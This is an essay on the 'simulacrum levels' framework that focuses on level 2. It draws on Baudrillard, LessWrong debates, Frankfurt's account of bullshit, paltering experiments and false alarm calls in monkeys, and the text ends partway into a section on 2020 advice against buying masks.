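# Simulacrum level 2: lying that still tracks the truth

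## The four levels and where they came from

Simulacrum levels are a way of sorting statements by what the speaker is doing with them. The standard example is the sentence "There's a lion across the river". In March 2020 a user called Strawperson ran it through all four levels, in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong under *Simulacra and Subjectivity* (2020) by Benquo, the username of the writer Ben Hoffman. The four meanings come to this:

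- Level 1: There is a lion across the river.
- Level 2: I don't want to cross the river, or I don't want you to.
- Level 3: I'm one of the popular kids, and we are too cool to cross.
- Level 4: Opposing expansion across the river tested well with undecided voters in my district.

People at level 1 say the sentence because they believe it. At level 2 they say it to influence what listeners believe about the far bank, and therefore whether they go there. At level 3 they say it to show which group they belong to. At level 4 they say whatever is advantageous or feels right in the social game, and no longer care whether there is a lion.

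Strawperson told another user, who could follow the first three levels but not the fourth, that at level 3 you want your side to win, and at level 4 you want to be on the side that wins. Strawperson imagined a Soviet official who was a communist in the 1980s, a liberal democrat in the 1990s and a conservative nationalist by the 2010s. Benquo also answered, using a startup's business plan as an example. At level 1, the founders write the plan to find out whether the company is worth trying. At level 2, they publish a plan they don't expect to carry out, so that powerful competitors won't see what is coming and crush them. At level 3, they write one to feel like a real business. At level 4, they write one because investors want to see it, though nobody thinks anybody else cares whether it is true.

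### The reversal test

To identify a statement's level, people usually ask what would make the speaker say the opposite, because the wording does not show the level.

The levels differ in what would make a speaker change the statement "There's a lion across the river." At level 1, the speaker takes it back if somebody searches the far bank and finds no tracks. At level 3, the speaker changes it when the group does, and at level 4, when saying the opposite becomes more advantageous. At level 2, the speaker changes it when people start responding to it the opposite way. Suppose a woman has found berry bushes across the river and wants to keep them to herself. Saying there's a lion keeps the village at home. Then some young hunters arrive who run for the bridge whenever they hear of a lion, so she now has reason to say there isn't one. She would change her statement because her audience is different,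 even though nothing has changed on the far bank and she has learned nothing new about it.

This tests her motive, so it does not settle whether her first statement was false. There may have been a lion all along. Hoffman and Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who later wrote the fullest accounts of the scheme, disagree about whether a speaker who happens to be telling the truth can still be at level 2.

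The border between levels 2 and 4 is also less clear than the four answers suggest, because speakers at both levels say what benefits them. The difference is in how they benefit. The woman with the berries gains only if the villagers believe in the lion, whereas a politician gains from having taken the popular stance and might gain just as much if every voter knew the far bank was empty. In practice, audiences seldom reverse their reactions, so anyone who places a speaker at level 2 is usually guessing what that speaker would have said to different listeners.

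### From Baudrillard to LessWrong

The four steps predate the lion example. In *Simulacra and Simulation*, the French theorist Jean Baudrillard (1981) wrote about simulacra, meaning likenesses or copies, and listed four successive phases of the image. In the first, the image reflects "a profound reality". In the second, it "masks and denatures" that reality, or "masks and perverts" it in the translation in Baudrillard (1988), a volume of selected writings. In the third, it masks the absence of any such reality. In the fourth, it has no relation to any reality. He called an image in the first phase a good appearance and one in the second an evil appearance.

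Baudrillard wrote about signs and whole societies, and had little interest in what one person is trying to do when talking to another. But he did discuss faking, in a passage that comes close to the later idea of level 2. Someone who pretends to be ill can stay in bed and let others draw the conclusion. Someone who simulates an illness produces some of the symptoms, so a doctor can treat them neither as ill nor as well. Baudrillard wrote that pretence leaves the principle of reality intact, and that the difference between true and false is still there but masked.

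The stages reached LessWrong through an email exchange between Hoffman and Jessica Taylor, which Hoffman posted in April 2019. They had been discussing job titles that no longer describe anybody's job, and the problem reminded Taylor of Baudrillard's book. She had not yet read it and worked from Wikipedia's summary, which she shortened to honesty, lies, bullshit and power games.

In March 2020, Hoffman's *Simulacra and Subjectivity* retold the stages as a story about a band of people looking for food. At first they use words to maintain a shared map of the world, so when one of them says where the food is, the band can go there. Then people notice that they can tamper with the map. Somebody reports a lion where he knows there is food, to keep the food for himself. The lion report began as a lie in Hoffman's story, and Strawperson turned it into a sentence that a speaker could use at any level.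 Later, "There's food over there" becomes a call to march, and the band treats any argument about the food as an argument about marching. In the end, every assertion is a move in a game in which the players try to think a bit ahead of one another, "but not too far ahead".

The forum member habryka, who promoted Benquo's post to LessWrong's curated list, commented that the levels had taken him weeks to grasp and that the explanation was "still not amazing". Mowshowitz then took over much of the explaining. In June 2020 he published a long account that used Covid-19 as its running example, with a warning about a pandemic coming from China in place of the lion.

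In a second post, in August, Zvi Mowshowitz tried to show that the lion version and Baudrillard's version describe the same four levels. He argued that the lion version describes the motive behind a statement, while Baudrillard's describes the relation between a symbol and reality, usually for a whole system rather than a single remark. In an example he borrowed from Michael Vassar, a court reflects justice, a corrupt judge distorts it, a Soviet show trial conceals the absence of real courts, and a trial by combat involves no concept of justice. The corrupt judge is at level 2 in both versions. His verdict is worth a bribe only as long as people believe it is a real court's finding.

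The fit is worse at the higher levels. In a LessWrong thread, *What is meant by Simulcra Levels*, one contributor argued that the scheme conflates two ideas: copies drifting away from an original, and the difference between talk about the physical world and talk about the social one. Forum member Chris Leong's example of public prayer shows drift alone. Believers pray sincerely, then others pretend to believe because prayer brings status, and eventually praying becomes a social move with its own rules. None of these people need be showing which team they are on, which is what level 3 came to mean in the lion version. Zvi Mowshowitz later granted part of this in *Simulacra Levels Summary*, writing that Baudrillard's definition misses the essential nature of level 3, its concern with association and coalitions. The confusion matters less for level 2, because a false report of a lion is both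 a bad copy of reality and a statement about the physical world.

### What separates level 2 from the others

The four levels divide in half in more than one way, and level 2 keeps different company each time.

Levels 1 and 2 both concern facts, while levels 3 and 4 concern alliances. The woman with the berries cares what is on the far bank and what the villagers think is there. Baudrillard drew the line in the same place, putting the "decisive turning point" between signs that hide something and signs that hide the fact that there is nothing. Level 2 lies are the first kind, because the liar still has something to hide.

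Hoffman divided the levels differently, pairing level 1 with level 3 and level 2 with level 4. He thought that presenting the levels as a sequence obscured the resemblance within each pair, which he explained with a distinction between subject and object. Something is "subject" for people when it is part of how they make sense of the world, and "object" when it is a thing outside them that they can use. At level 1, people think with the shared map. At level 2, they treat the map as an object to manipulate, which Hoffman labelled "Objectivity as Object (lying)". At level 3, people make sense of the world through their relationships and identities, as people at level 1 do through the map, and become disoriented when they lose one. A comment under his post gives forced retirement as an example. At level 4, people treat the relationships themselves as objects to manipulate.

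| | Facts | Alliances |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker takes them as given | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| The speaker manipulates them | Level 2 | Level 4 |

In this arrangement, level 3 is not always a stage of decay that follows lying. Much body language has no factual content to distort, and Hoffman counted it as naturally level 3. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a similar grid, which appears in *What is meant by Simulcra Levels*. Its columns are truth and teams, and its rows separate people who follow a simple rule ("say it if it's true") from people who choose their words based on the consequences. In this grid, lying is one special case of level 2.

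Mowshowitz accepts the parallel between levels 2 and 4 as a metaphor but thinks it leaves out half of level 4. He thinks most people at level 4 say whatever feels like the thing to say, without scheming, and have largely lost the ability to reason about physical consequences. If he is right, the people at level 2 are rather different from most of those at level 4. Someone who lies to a village about a lion has to work out what the villagers will believe and what they will then do, a kind of planning he thinks most people at level 4 don't do.

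His summary also contains the most practical test for telling level 2 from level 3, which is what the speaker needs from the audience. A level 2 speaker expects listeners to take the words as a report about the world and act accordingly, while a level 3 speaker does not. A level 3 claim does need some plausibility, since a group can lose face when somebody exposes its slogan as obvious nonsense, but nobody has to change their route to the river because of it. Level 2 therefore depends on level 1. If the villagers now hear "There's a lion across the river" only as something the popular kids say, the woman's warning will not protect her berries, and an honest witness who has just seen a lion will have the same trouble.

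### Is this what Baudrillard meant?

LessWrong's version of the levels probably doesn't match Baudrillard's. A commenter under Mowshowitz's August post complained that the forum had been building an elaborate scheme on a misreading, begun by two people who had read only the Wikipedia summary. In the commenter's view, LessWrong's writers treat level 1 as an ideal from which conversation has fallen. Hoffman himself had admitted to "something of a fall-from grace feel". Baudrillard made the far more drastic claim that level 1 had vanished completely and level 2 was disappearing too.

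The commenter reads Baudrillard correctly on this point. Baudrillard wrote that only "vestiges" of the real persist, here and there in the desert, and that the real will never again have the chance to produce itself. In a passage included in the 1988 selection, he wrote that Disneyland exists to conceal the fact that the America around it is no longer real either, so false representation is no longer the issue. If he was right, an ordinary lie about a lion is nearly obsolete, because it needs a truth to cover up. Another commenter under Mowshowitz's post found it hard to reconcile Baudrillard's view with being hungry and about to go and pick up a burrito.

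Mowshowitz had already answered this complaint in the post itself. He said he was keeping Baudrillard's definition of the four levels and "tossing essentially everything else away". He was still reading the book, thought many of its sentences were outright false, and rejected its attack on markets and mass production, which he thinks do more than most things to keep people in touch with physical reality.

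That seems good enough for using the scheme as a tool, since whether people say "There's a lion across the river" for four different kinds of reason does not depend on what a French theorist meant in 1981. But his authority can't support the scheme, which matters most for the claim that groups slide from each level to the next over time. Mowshowitz holds that each level tends to beat the one before it, until neglected reality "smacks us in the face" and people attend to facts again. The forum member Jay Molstad had expressed the same idea by adding a fifth line to Strawperson's list, saying that the lion is now right here. The idea is plausible, but the posts support it with illustrations, not records of groups that went through the sequence.

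The commenter who raised the complaint offered a different account, with no more evidence for it. The commenter suggested that people generally converse at level 2, moving up when their access to resources they don't produce is at stake and down when they help produce something. If that is even roughly right, conversation never declined much from level 1, because most of it starts at level 2.

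## Level 2 as lying by a speaker who knows the truth

If most conversation starts at level 2, it matters whether level 2 means lying. Hoffman and Taylor thought it did. In Hoffman's story, a man falsely reports a lion so that he can hoard food. He can do this only because he knows what is really there. Otherwise he would have nothing to hoard and no reason to say the lion was in one place rather than another.

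This reading has the merit of giving level 2 a clear boundary, since anyone who knows what the speaker believed can compare it with what he said. In an early post on the levels, Mowshowitz drew the boundary in the same place. He put selective truth-telling just short of level 2 and wrote that the full transition comes "when you're willing to lie".

This reading also explains the damage that lying does. Each false report of a lion makes the shared map less accurate, and in Benquo's telling, people start "dissociating from the maps we make". Yet the liar still cares about the facts, as an honest witness does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars from bullshitters on similar grounds. Looking back on his exchange with Taylor, Hoffman wrote that the distinction between levels 1 and 2 was "not very interesting" compared with what separates both from the later levels.

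### The manager who manages nobody

Hoffman's other main example was the job title. At first, companies call people managers because they manage. Other employers then favour applicants who have held the title, since they have practice managing and somebody with money at stake chose them for the role. At level 2, companies notice that the title is useful and start giving it out as a perk. It becomes weaker evidence of what someone does, though it may become stronger evidence that they are good at getting titles. Hoffman mentioned the common advice that early startup employees should negotiate for an impressive title, because if the company grows it will be awkward not to make them senior executives.

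*What is meant by Simulcra Levels*, by Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong member who posts as Raemon, retells a passage in which the people who profit are those who can "track the map and reality separately". They know both what a job title will get them and what the job involves. An employee who forgets that her title is inflated may take a job she can't do.

It is harder to say who lied, because the company did grant the title and the employee reports it accurately. Arnold pointed out to Hoffman that the meaning of "manager" can drift in small steps from running a team to getting the perks. He thought something deceptive had happened along the way, but wasn't sure that any single use of the word was a lie. His test case was the chief executive of an organisation that is little more than one person in a basement. Hoffman replied that using the title there was a lie, and the kind he would recommend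 to a friend in that position.

Another commenter, who interviewed job applicants, objected that competent recruiters know what different companies' titles mean and discount them. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), the economists Bertomeu and Cheynel define a lie as a departure from what the language prescribes, and deception as leaving the listener with a belief that differs from the speaker's own. In their model, a rational listener corrects for any bias she can predict, so an exaggeration that everybody expects is a lie that deceives nobody. The truth can then mislead, because if every other analyst is called a vice president, one who calls herself an analyst may be mistaken for a clerk.

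Hoffman and Taylor's reading therefore fits job titles best in the early period, while enough employers still take them at face value. Once everybody discounts the titles, "vice president" may still be false by its dictionary definition, but unlike the lion report, it no longer deceives anyone.

### Three senses of tracking the truth

A lie can track the truth in three senses, and the lion story combines them.

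The speaker at level 2 keeps an accurate private map. He benefits from the lie because his map is accurate, but he can lie without an accurate one. If he warns others of a lion to keep them away from food, and he is wrong about the food and there really is a lion, he has still told them something he believed was false. His map can also become inaccurate over time. In a reply under his own post, Benquo distinguished people who knowingly go along with a fiction, and would give a clear answer if asked whether it meant anything, from people who adjust their story for advantage and then feel they have to rationalise it. He wrote that the second habit "contaminates your models of what's going on". A man who has warned of the lion for years and come to believe in it avoids the place himself, so he no longer benefits from the lie.

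The lie tracks the truth in another sense, because it has to fit the facts well enough to be plausible. The man has to name an animal that lives in the area and a place that nobody else has just visited. Villagers who don't believe him can still learn a little from what he says, for instance that lions sometimes come down to the river.

The remaining sense concerns the listeners, who still treat the words as a report. No single liar controls whether they do. Each liar relies on the trust that honest speakers have built up, and uses up some of it.

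In a society where lying is normal, speakers can still have their private maps of reality and tell plausible lies after most of the trust has gone. Mowshowitz described such a society in his August 2020 post. People no longer take claims at face value, and assume that anyone talking to them is probably "out to sell you a bill of goods". It no longer makes sense to them that somebody might say a thing simply because it is true. But speakers must still pretend that every claim is true, which Mowshowitz thought maintains "a relatively strong link to the underlying reality".

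People in such a society still have a reason to lie, because listeners don't have to trust a warning to act on it. They only have to think it likely enough to be true, given what they stand to lose.

### How much lying a warning can survive

An example with invented numbers shows where the limit is. Suppose there is a lion across the river on 10% of days. A villager who crosses gains 1 if there is no lion and loses 4 if there is, so crossing is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a lion is below 20%. With no other information, the villagers cross.

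Each morning one villager, chosen by lot, goes to look and reports back. Honest villagers warn only when they see a lion. A share of the village, *f*, always warns. The others know how large this share is but not who belongs to it. Every day with a lion produces a warning, while a day without one produces a warning only if a liar is reporting. After a warning, the chance of a lion is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*f*).

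| Share who always warn | Chance of a lion after a warning | What the villagers do | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Stay home | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 36% | Stay home | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 22% | Stay home | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 18% | Cross anyway | 0.50 |

When a fifth of the villagers lie, nearly two warnings in three are false, but everybody still stays home. This is roughly the society Mowshowitz described, where people are generally suspicious but lies still work. Above about *f* = 0.44, villagers ignore all warnings, so lies stop working. They also ignore a woman who has just seen a lion, and on one day in ten they walk into it.

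Lying harms the villagers while they still heed the warnings. Their average gain falls steadily as lying spreads, and by the time they stop listening, the warnings have become worthless to them.

More lying can persist when ignoring a true warning does more harm. If the loss from meeting the lion is 8 instead of 4, the villagers stay home whenever the chance of a lion is above 11%, and warnings keep working until about 89% of the village lies. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) similarly argue in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* that a high rate of false alarms can persist among animals when ignoring a real alarm is very harmful and responding to a false one does little harm.

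The tufted capuchin monkeys they studied in Argentina come close to acting out Hoffman's story. When dominant monkeys monopolise some food, lower-ranking ones give the call for a predator on the ground. The others often run higher into the trees, and the caller gets at the food. Listeners discount these calls during competition over food. They still look around, but they flee less often than at other times.

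To find out how the monkeys knew, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt recorded real alarms, mostly by showing the monkeys model ocelots and snakes, and false ones, mostly around platforms of bananas. They then played back both kinds when there was no food to fight over. The monkeys reacted to both about equally often, and the recordings sounded almost the same. Their scepticism therefore seems to depend on the situation. The invented villagers do worse, because they apply one level of suspicion to everybody. Real villagers could doubt a lion report from someone standing beside a berry bush and still believe one from someone running for her life.

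The parallel has limits. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt call the alarms functionally deceptive, which does not imply that the caller intends to deceive, so the alarms are not evidence of lying in Hoffman's sense. Not all monkeys grow sceptical, either. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) reports false alarms in that species too, but listeners responded more often when competition for food was high.

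The villagers also don't know who has something to gain from lying. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that when a listener knows the speaker's interests differ from their own, the speaker can in effect convey only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer their interests are, the more informative talk can be. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses their model as a benchmark for advice from language models, gives figures for the case where the truth is a number between 0 and 1. An adviser who wants the listener to act on a number 0.01 too high can distinguish seven ranges, and one who wants it 0.12 too high can distinguish only two. Hoffman's liar does better than these advisers because his neighbours don't know he has found food.

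### Does lying decay into level 3?

Hoffman thought lying could do more than make people ignore warnings. Once what people say has drifted far enough from reality, he wrote, a report about food can become a call to march, though it still sounds like a description. He saw descriptive language persist in the same way in medicine, where clear evidence that someone can heal isn't enough to get them a physician's privileges, yet people still justify those privileges by citing expertise in healing.

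The village example supports about half of this. Enough lying does make a warning uninformative. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), which applies Crawford and Sobel's model to organisations, describes an end state in which messages have no connection to the truth, listeners ignore them, and "communication becomes ritual". But people who stop believing warnings don't have to start using them as signs of group membership. They might just ignore them, or go and look for themselves. Liars also gain nothing from a false warning that nobody heeds, so if lying has any downside for them, some will stop, and the warnings will start working again. Lying could stay close to the point where warnings stop working indefinitely, without turning into anything else.

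In *What is meant by Simulcra Levels*, Daniel Kokotajlo thought communities have an obvious tendency to slide from level 1 to level 2, but he called the slide from level 2 to level 3 "less obvious" and only "somewhat plausible".

Something else has to give the empty words a new use, and two later LessWrong posts suggest what. *A Crisper Explanation of Simulacrum Levels* attributes the change to disagreements that nobody can settle by testing. Rival views of the world survive, and their supporters recruit others, become entrenched and grow attached to their views. Listeners start examining statements for signs of the speaker's loyalties, and eventually speakers only need to look loyal. This process can start with lies or with two honest people agreeing to disagree.

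*Simulacrum 3 As Stag-Hunt Strategy* explains level 3 without decay. In a stag hunt, everyone who hunts the stag does well if all the others do too, and gets nothing if even one person settles for a rabbit. Somebody makes a transparently bad argument that the stag is always the right choice. The others pretend to be fooled, see one another pretending, and set off together. The post's real example is a graph in T-Mobile's 2016 annual report that put almost perfectly linear figures on an unrelated curve, making growth seem to speed up. The post's best guess is that the graph was never meant to fool serious investors, who played along because a phone network becomes more valuable as more people invest in it. This is a guess about motives, but it shows how people could reach level 3 by cooperating.

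Arnold doubted that the levels arose in order. He speculated that ancient hunter-gatherers came to understand physical and social reality together, and said he wouldn't be surprised if social reality was older than language. If so, people may have used words for social purposes from the start, with no honest period before that. Mowshowitz replied that level 1 did come first and that the progression is real, though he agreed that the scheme is useful even without the progression. He had himself described a route from level 1 to level 3 that skips lying. In some games and some politics, people choose their words mainly to build coalitions, while everybody understands that lying is not allowed.

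Arnold preferred to apply the idea of decay to particular maps, such as job titles, rather than to whole societies. That claim is safer, but even job titles don't clearly end up at level 3. In Hoffman's third stage, a title like "Vice President of Sorting" no longer impresses anyone in the industry, though its holder gets to feel like a member of the managerial class and her parents are probably impressed. Arnold pointed out that such a title reveals little about whose side she is on. Interviewers can't rely on the title, so they go back to asking what she actually did.

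Hoffman believed the decay could be reversed, mainly by competition over something more basic than words. For example, an army that can accurately map the terrain, its enemies and itself will badly beat one that can't. He thought the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, in which investors bought companies largely with borrowed money, had a similar effect for a while. He didn't expect the liars to help much. He argued that once honest speakers are a minority, most people at level 2 will do better by accommodating level 3 than by rebuilding a world in which their opponents are more formidable.

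The village numbers support the same conclusion. An entirely honest village averages 0.90 a day and one where people have stopped listening averages 0.50, so the honest village should win a contest between them, even though a liar in either village gains whenever his neighbours believe him. But Hoffman gave no figures for his armies or buyouts. He also described the buyers as cutting whatever a "level-1 or -2 business" didn't need, so on his account competition for profit can remove level 3 and leave the lying in place.

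## Level 2 as saying whatever produces the wanted belief, true or false

For Zvi Mowshowitz, a statement is at level 2 when the speaker says it for what it will lead people to do and doesn't care whether it is true. In an early post he had put the boundary at willingness to lie, but in June 2020 he wrote that a level 2 statement can be true and that the speaker can believe it. In his later summary, he called the idea that it must be a lie the "key misunderstanding" of level 2. He thinks people at level 2 usually say things that are mostly or entirely true, since "the truth is the best lie".

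The motive can be selfish or well-meaning. One person might warn of a pandemic coming from China because they want to sell hand sanitizer at a premium. Another might deny it to stop people hoarding masks, or to protect Chinese people from hostility. Mowshowitz thought speakers often make such statements for the listener's own good.

He isn't fully consistent, since he also labels level 2 "Manipulation of Perception" and then "Lies" in a list in the same summary. But he wrote the longer explanation to correct people who take that label literally, so it is the better guide to what he means.

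### Four decision rules

Mowshowitz's June 2020 post describes several kinds of speaker, four of which are relevant here. They differ in how they take into account whether they believe a statement and whether they prefer its effect to that of saying the opposite. In the table, a warning about the lion "helps" if the speaker prefers what people do after a warning to what they do after an all-clear.

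| | Believes there is a lion, warning helps | Believes there is a lion, warning hurts | Believes there is no lion, warning helps | Believes there is no lion, warning hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Warns | Warns | Denies it | Denies it |
| Trickster | Warns | Denies it | Warns | Denies it |
| Sage | Warns | Says nothing | Says nothing | Denies it |
| Pragmatist | Warns | Warns, unless the harm is too great | Denies it, unless the benefit is too great | Denies it |

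The Oracle considers only level 1 and the Trickster only level 2. The Sage considers both and speaks only when they agree. The Pragmatist weighs them against each other, so she tells unwelcome truths up to a point and lies beyond it. Mowshowitz thought almost everyone has such a breaking point.

The Trickster and the Oracle differ only in the two middle columns, so a Trickster whose wishes happen to fit the facts can go a long time without saying anything false. A mother who wants to keep her children away from danger will warn them of a lion whenever there is one. She might also warn them of a lion when there is a tiger, if tigers don't frighten them enough. Mowshowitz gives a similar case with a group instead of children.

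Listeners can learn something from any speaker whose rule they know. An Oracle's warning is evidence about the lion, while a Trickster's is evidence about what he wants people to do, and Mowshowitz recommended reading the Trickster's warning that way. If the villagers know a Sage wants them to cross, and she won't say whether there is a lion, there probably is one. To keep them from inferring this from her silence, she would also have to keep quiet on days when the far bank is safe.

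A commenter suggested adding a Teacher, who wants people to end up with accurate beliefs. Suppose she thinks a pandemic is coming from Italy, somebody asks whether one is coming from China, and she can answer only yes or no. She says yes, because that leaves the questioner closer to the truth. She is hard to place using Mowshowitz's wording because she is willing to say something false but cares a great deal about whether the listener's beliefs are accurate. The Trickster cares about the truth of his words and the accuracy of the listener's beliefs only as a means to what he wants.

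### The tiger hunter

In Mowshowitz's clearest example of indifference to the truth, a man with a shotgun wants a tiger's head as a trophy, and there is a tiger across the river. He wants the group to cross, so he tells them there is no lion. He would say this whether or not he knew of one.

The hunter can care about the facts without caring whether what he says is true. He has to know where the tiger is, that his companions are afraid of lions, and that they will believe him. He also has a reason to find out whether there is a lion, since it could spoil the hunt or kill him. But if he found one and still wanted to go, he would tell the others the far bank was clear.

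The man in Hoffman's food example is similar to the hunter, since nothing in the story requires him to have looked for lions. But he probably believes there are none, because he plans to go there himself, and that belief makes his report a lie, whereas the hunter may have no opinion.

Two of the three senses in which a lie can track the truth still apply to the hunter. His companions have to take his denial as a report, and it has to be plausible, so it would fail if there were fresh lion tracks by the bridge. But he doesn't need accurate beliefs about what he is denying, only about whatever decides whether his plan will work.

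### Is the hunter lying or bullshitting?

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied.

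By this definition, the hunter lies if he believes there is a lion, but not if he has no opinion. Some philosophers define lying more broadly. Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement, and Seana Shiffrin counts people as liars if they flatly assert something they are agnostic about. They would call the hunter a liar in both cases. But if he believes the far bank is clear, he isn't lying by any of these definitions, even though he would have said the same thing whatever he believed.

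Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, has a word for someone who says whatever produces the wanted belief, "bullshitter". He wrote that liars and truth-tellers play on opposite sides "in the same game", because both respond to the facts as they understand them. A liar has to think he knows the truth, but a bullshitter doesn't have to and pays no attention to it. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this indifference to truth and falsity "alethic indifference". It is very close to what Mowshowitz says about level 2.

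Yet Taylor put lies at stage 2 and bullshit at stage 3 in *Excerpts from a larger discussion about simulacra*. A commenter under Zvi Mowshowitz's August 2020 post quoted Frankfurt at length and similarly put lies at level 2 and bullshit about physical facts at level 3.

One of Frankfurt's own examples supports them. A Fourth of July orator who talks grandly about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance doesn't care what his audience believes about American history, but he wants them to think of him as a patriot. This is close to level 3 in the lion version. The tiger hunter, by contrast, gets nothing unless his companions believe him about the lion.

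Taylor's arrangement and Mowshowitz's definition therefore rely on different features of bullshit. Neither the orator nor the hunter cares whether their statements are true, but only the hunter needs people to believe them. Frankfurt used the word for both kinds of speaker. He also found classic examples in advertising and public relations, where skilled people use market research and psychological testing to get every word right. Much of their work is meant to change what customers believe about a product, so it is closer to what the hunter does than to what the orator does.

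A Trickster who says whatever produces the belief he wants can lie, bullshit or tell the truth. If he denies there is a lion while believing there is one, he lies. If he denies it with no idea whether there is one, he bullshits. If he thinks there is no lion, he says what he believes, though not because he believes it. Hoffman and Taylor's reading is better for judging a particular statement, since it depends on what the speaker believed at the time. Mowshowitz's is better for deciding whether to rely on the speaker later, when the facts may no longer suit him.

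### Misleading truths

Misleading truths are harder to fit into Mowshowitz's definition than he suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino that week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before. By the traditional definition of lying, she hasn't lied, though some philosophers count any intentionally deceptive statement as a lie.

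Mary may care very much that her sentence is true, since she can defend herself with it later. If level 2 requires indifference to the truth of one's statement, she doesn't qualify. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) makes a similar objection to Frankfurt, that his account fails for "truth-tracking" bullshit, such as graphs that are literally accurate but present the data deceptively. Mary even passes the Sage's test, because she believes what she says and likes its effect. The Sage's rule covers only whether the sentence is true, so it allows leaving John with a false belief, even though the Sage sounds discreet and honest.

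In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) tested how much this difference matters to speakers and listeners. They define paltering as using true statements to create a false impression. In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Sellers who admitted the trouble had a 30% chance of earning a $1 bonus. One group could instead say the car had never had problems, for an 80% chance. The other group could instead say it drove smoothly and had recently started without trouble in very cold weather, for a 60% chance.

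The misleading truth was used by 71% of the group offered it, while only 55% of the other group told the lie, although the lie paid more. Tricksters interested only in the money would have misled the buyer in both groups. The difference suggests that some people will mislead a buyer only if they can do it without saying anything false. The stakes were small and the buyer was imaginary, so the percentages may not apply to real car sales.

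Listeners seem to benefit much less from the speaker's scruples. In another experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a property and negotiated face to face with a buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use, which the buyer planned. Depending on the condition, the buyer admitted the plan, claimed to be planning homes, or said something true but misleading, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards the owners learned the real plan and rated the buyer's honesty.

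| Buyer's answer | Owners who expected commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept | Honesty rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between the lie and the misleading truth were not statistically significant. With so few owners, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but both answers lowered the price by more than $7 million.

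People who palter also judge their own honesty more kindly than their listeners do. In a later online negotiation between 98 pairs, Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter and others to be honest. The buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they learned the truth. These buyers made more profit when they reached a deal, but 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% for buyers told to be honest, so both groups earned about the same overall.

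The paper also reports a survey of 184 executives, in which 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% said they lied outright that often. This survey deserves more caution than the experiments. One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university found that she had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who handled the paper's data, three of the other authors report that she helped collect data for the survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth didn't know.

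The experiments support Mowshowitz on the effect on listeners, who end up with much the same false belief whether the words are true or not. They also show why the line Hoffman and Taylor draw at lying matters to speakers, since many people who are willing to manipulate someone else's beliefs still don't want to say something false.

### Choosing by rule or by consequences

In *My version of simulacra levels* (2023), Daniel Kokotajlo classifies a statement by which of four questions most influenced the speaker's choice to say it. A statement can therefore be level 2 even if the speaker cares somewhat about whether it is true.

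| | Truth | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Following a rule | Level 1: Is the statement true? | Level 3: Am I on the side that goes with it? |
| Weighing consequences | Level 2: What will it lead other people to believe? | Level 4: Which teams will it lead other people to back? |

This definition covers Mary's case. She may have insisted on a true sentence, but she chose this one over other true sentences because of what John would conclude. The definition also covers ordinary white lies, such as telling a host that the homemade hummus tastes great.

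But Kokotajlo's version risks counting too many statements as level 2. He asks speakers to notice why they made a statement "instead of saying nothing or not-P", where P is the statement, and a speaker's reason for not staying silent can differ from their reason for not saying the opposite. Suppose a man shouts to a friend that there is a lion behind her. He shouts instead of keeping quiet because of the effect on her, but he says there is a lion, rather than that there isn't, because he can see one. Few people would call this manipulation. The comparison with the opposite statement better separates level 2 from level 1, and it is also the one used in the reversal test.

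For a misleading truth like Mary's, the reversal test works better when applied to the belief she wanted John to have than to the words she used. If Valentino had been healthy, she would have given a different answer, so the truth did affect her words. But she would still have wanted John to believe that she hadn't seen Valentino.

Kokotajlo also suggests why people drift from level 1 into level 2. As long as listeners think a speaker may be following the rule of saying what is true, the speaker can predict which way a statement will move their beliefs. This makes it more tempting to choose statements for their consequences.

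Hoffman came to find the line between levels 1 and 2 uninteresting, and in the same review of *Excerpts from a larger discussion about simulacra* he suggested that names would probably work better than numbers. His lack of interest makes sense if the question is whether people still argue about the physical world, because honest witnesses and Tricksters both do. It makes less sense for a villager who has to decide whether to cross the river. She can treat an Oracle's "no lion" as a reason to go, but the same words from the tiger hunter give her almost no reason to think it is safe.

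### The advice against buying masks

On 29 February 2020, Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus". In the same post he warned that healthcare providers and their communities would be at risk if providers couldn't get masks for treating the sick.

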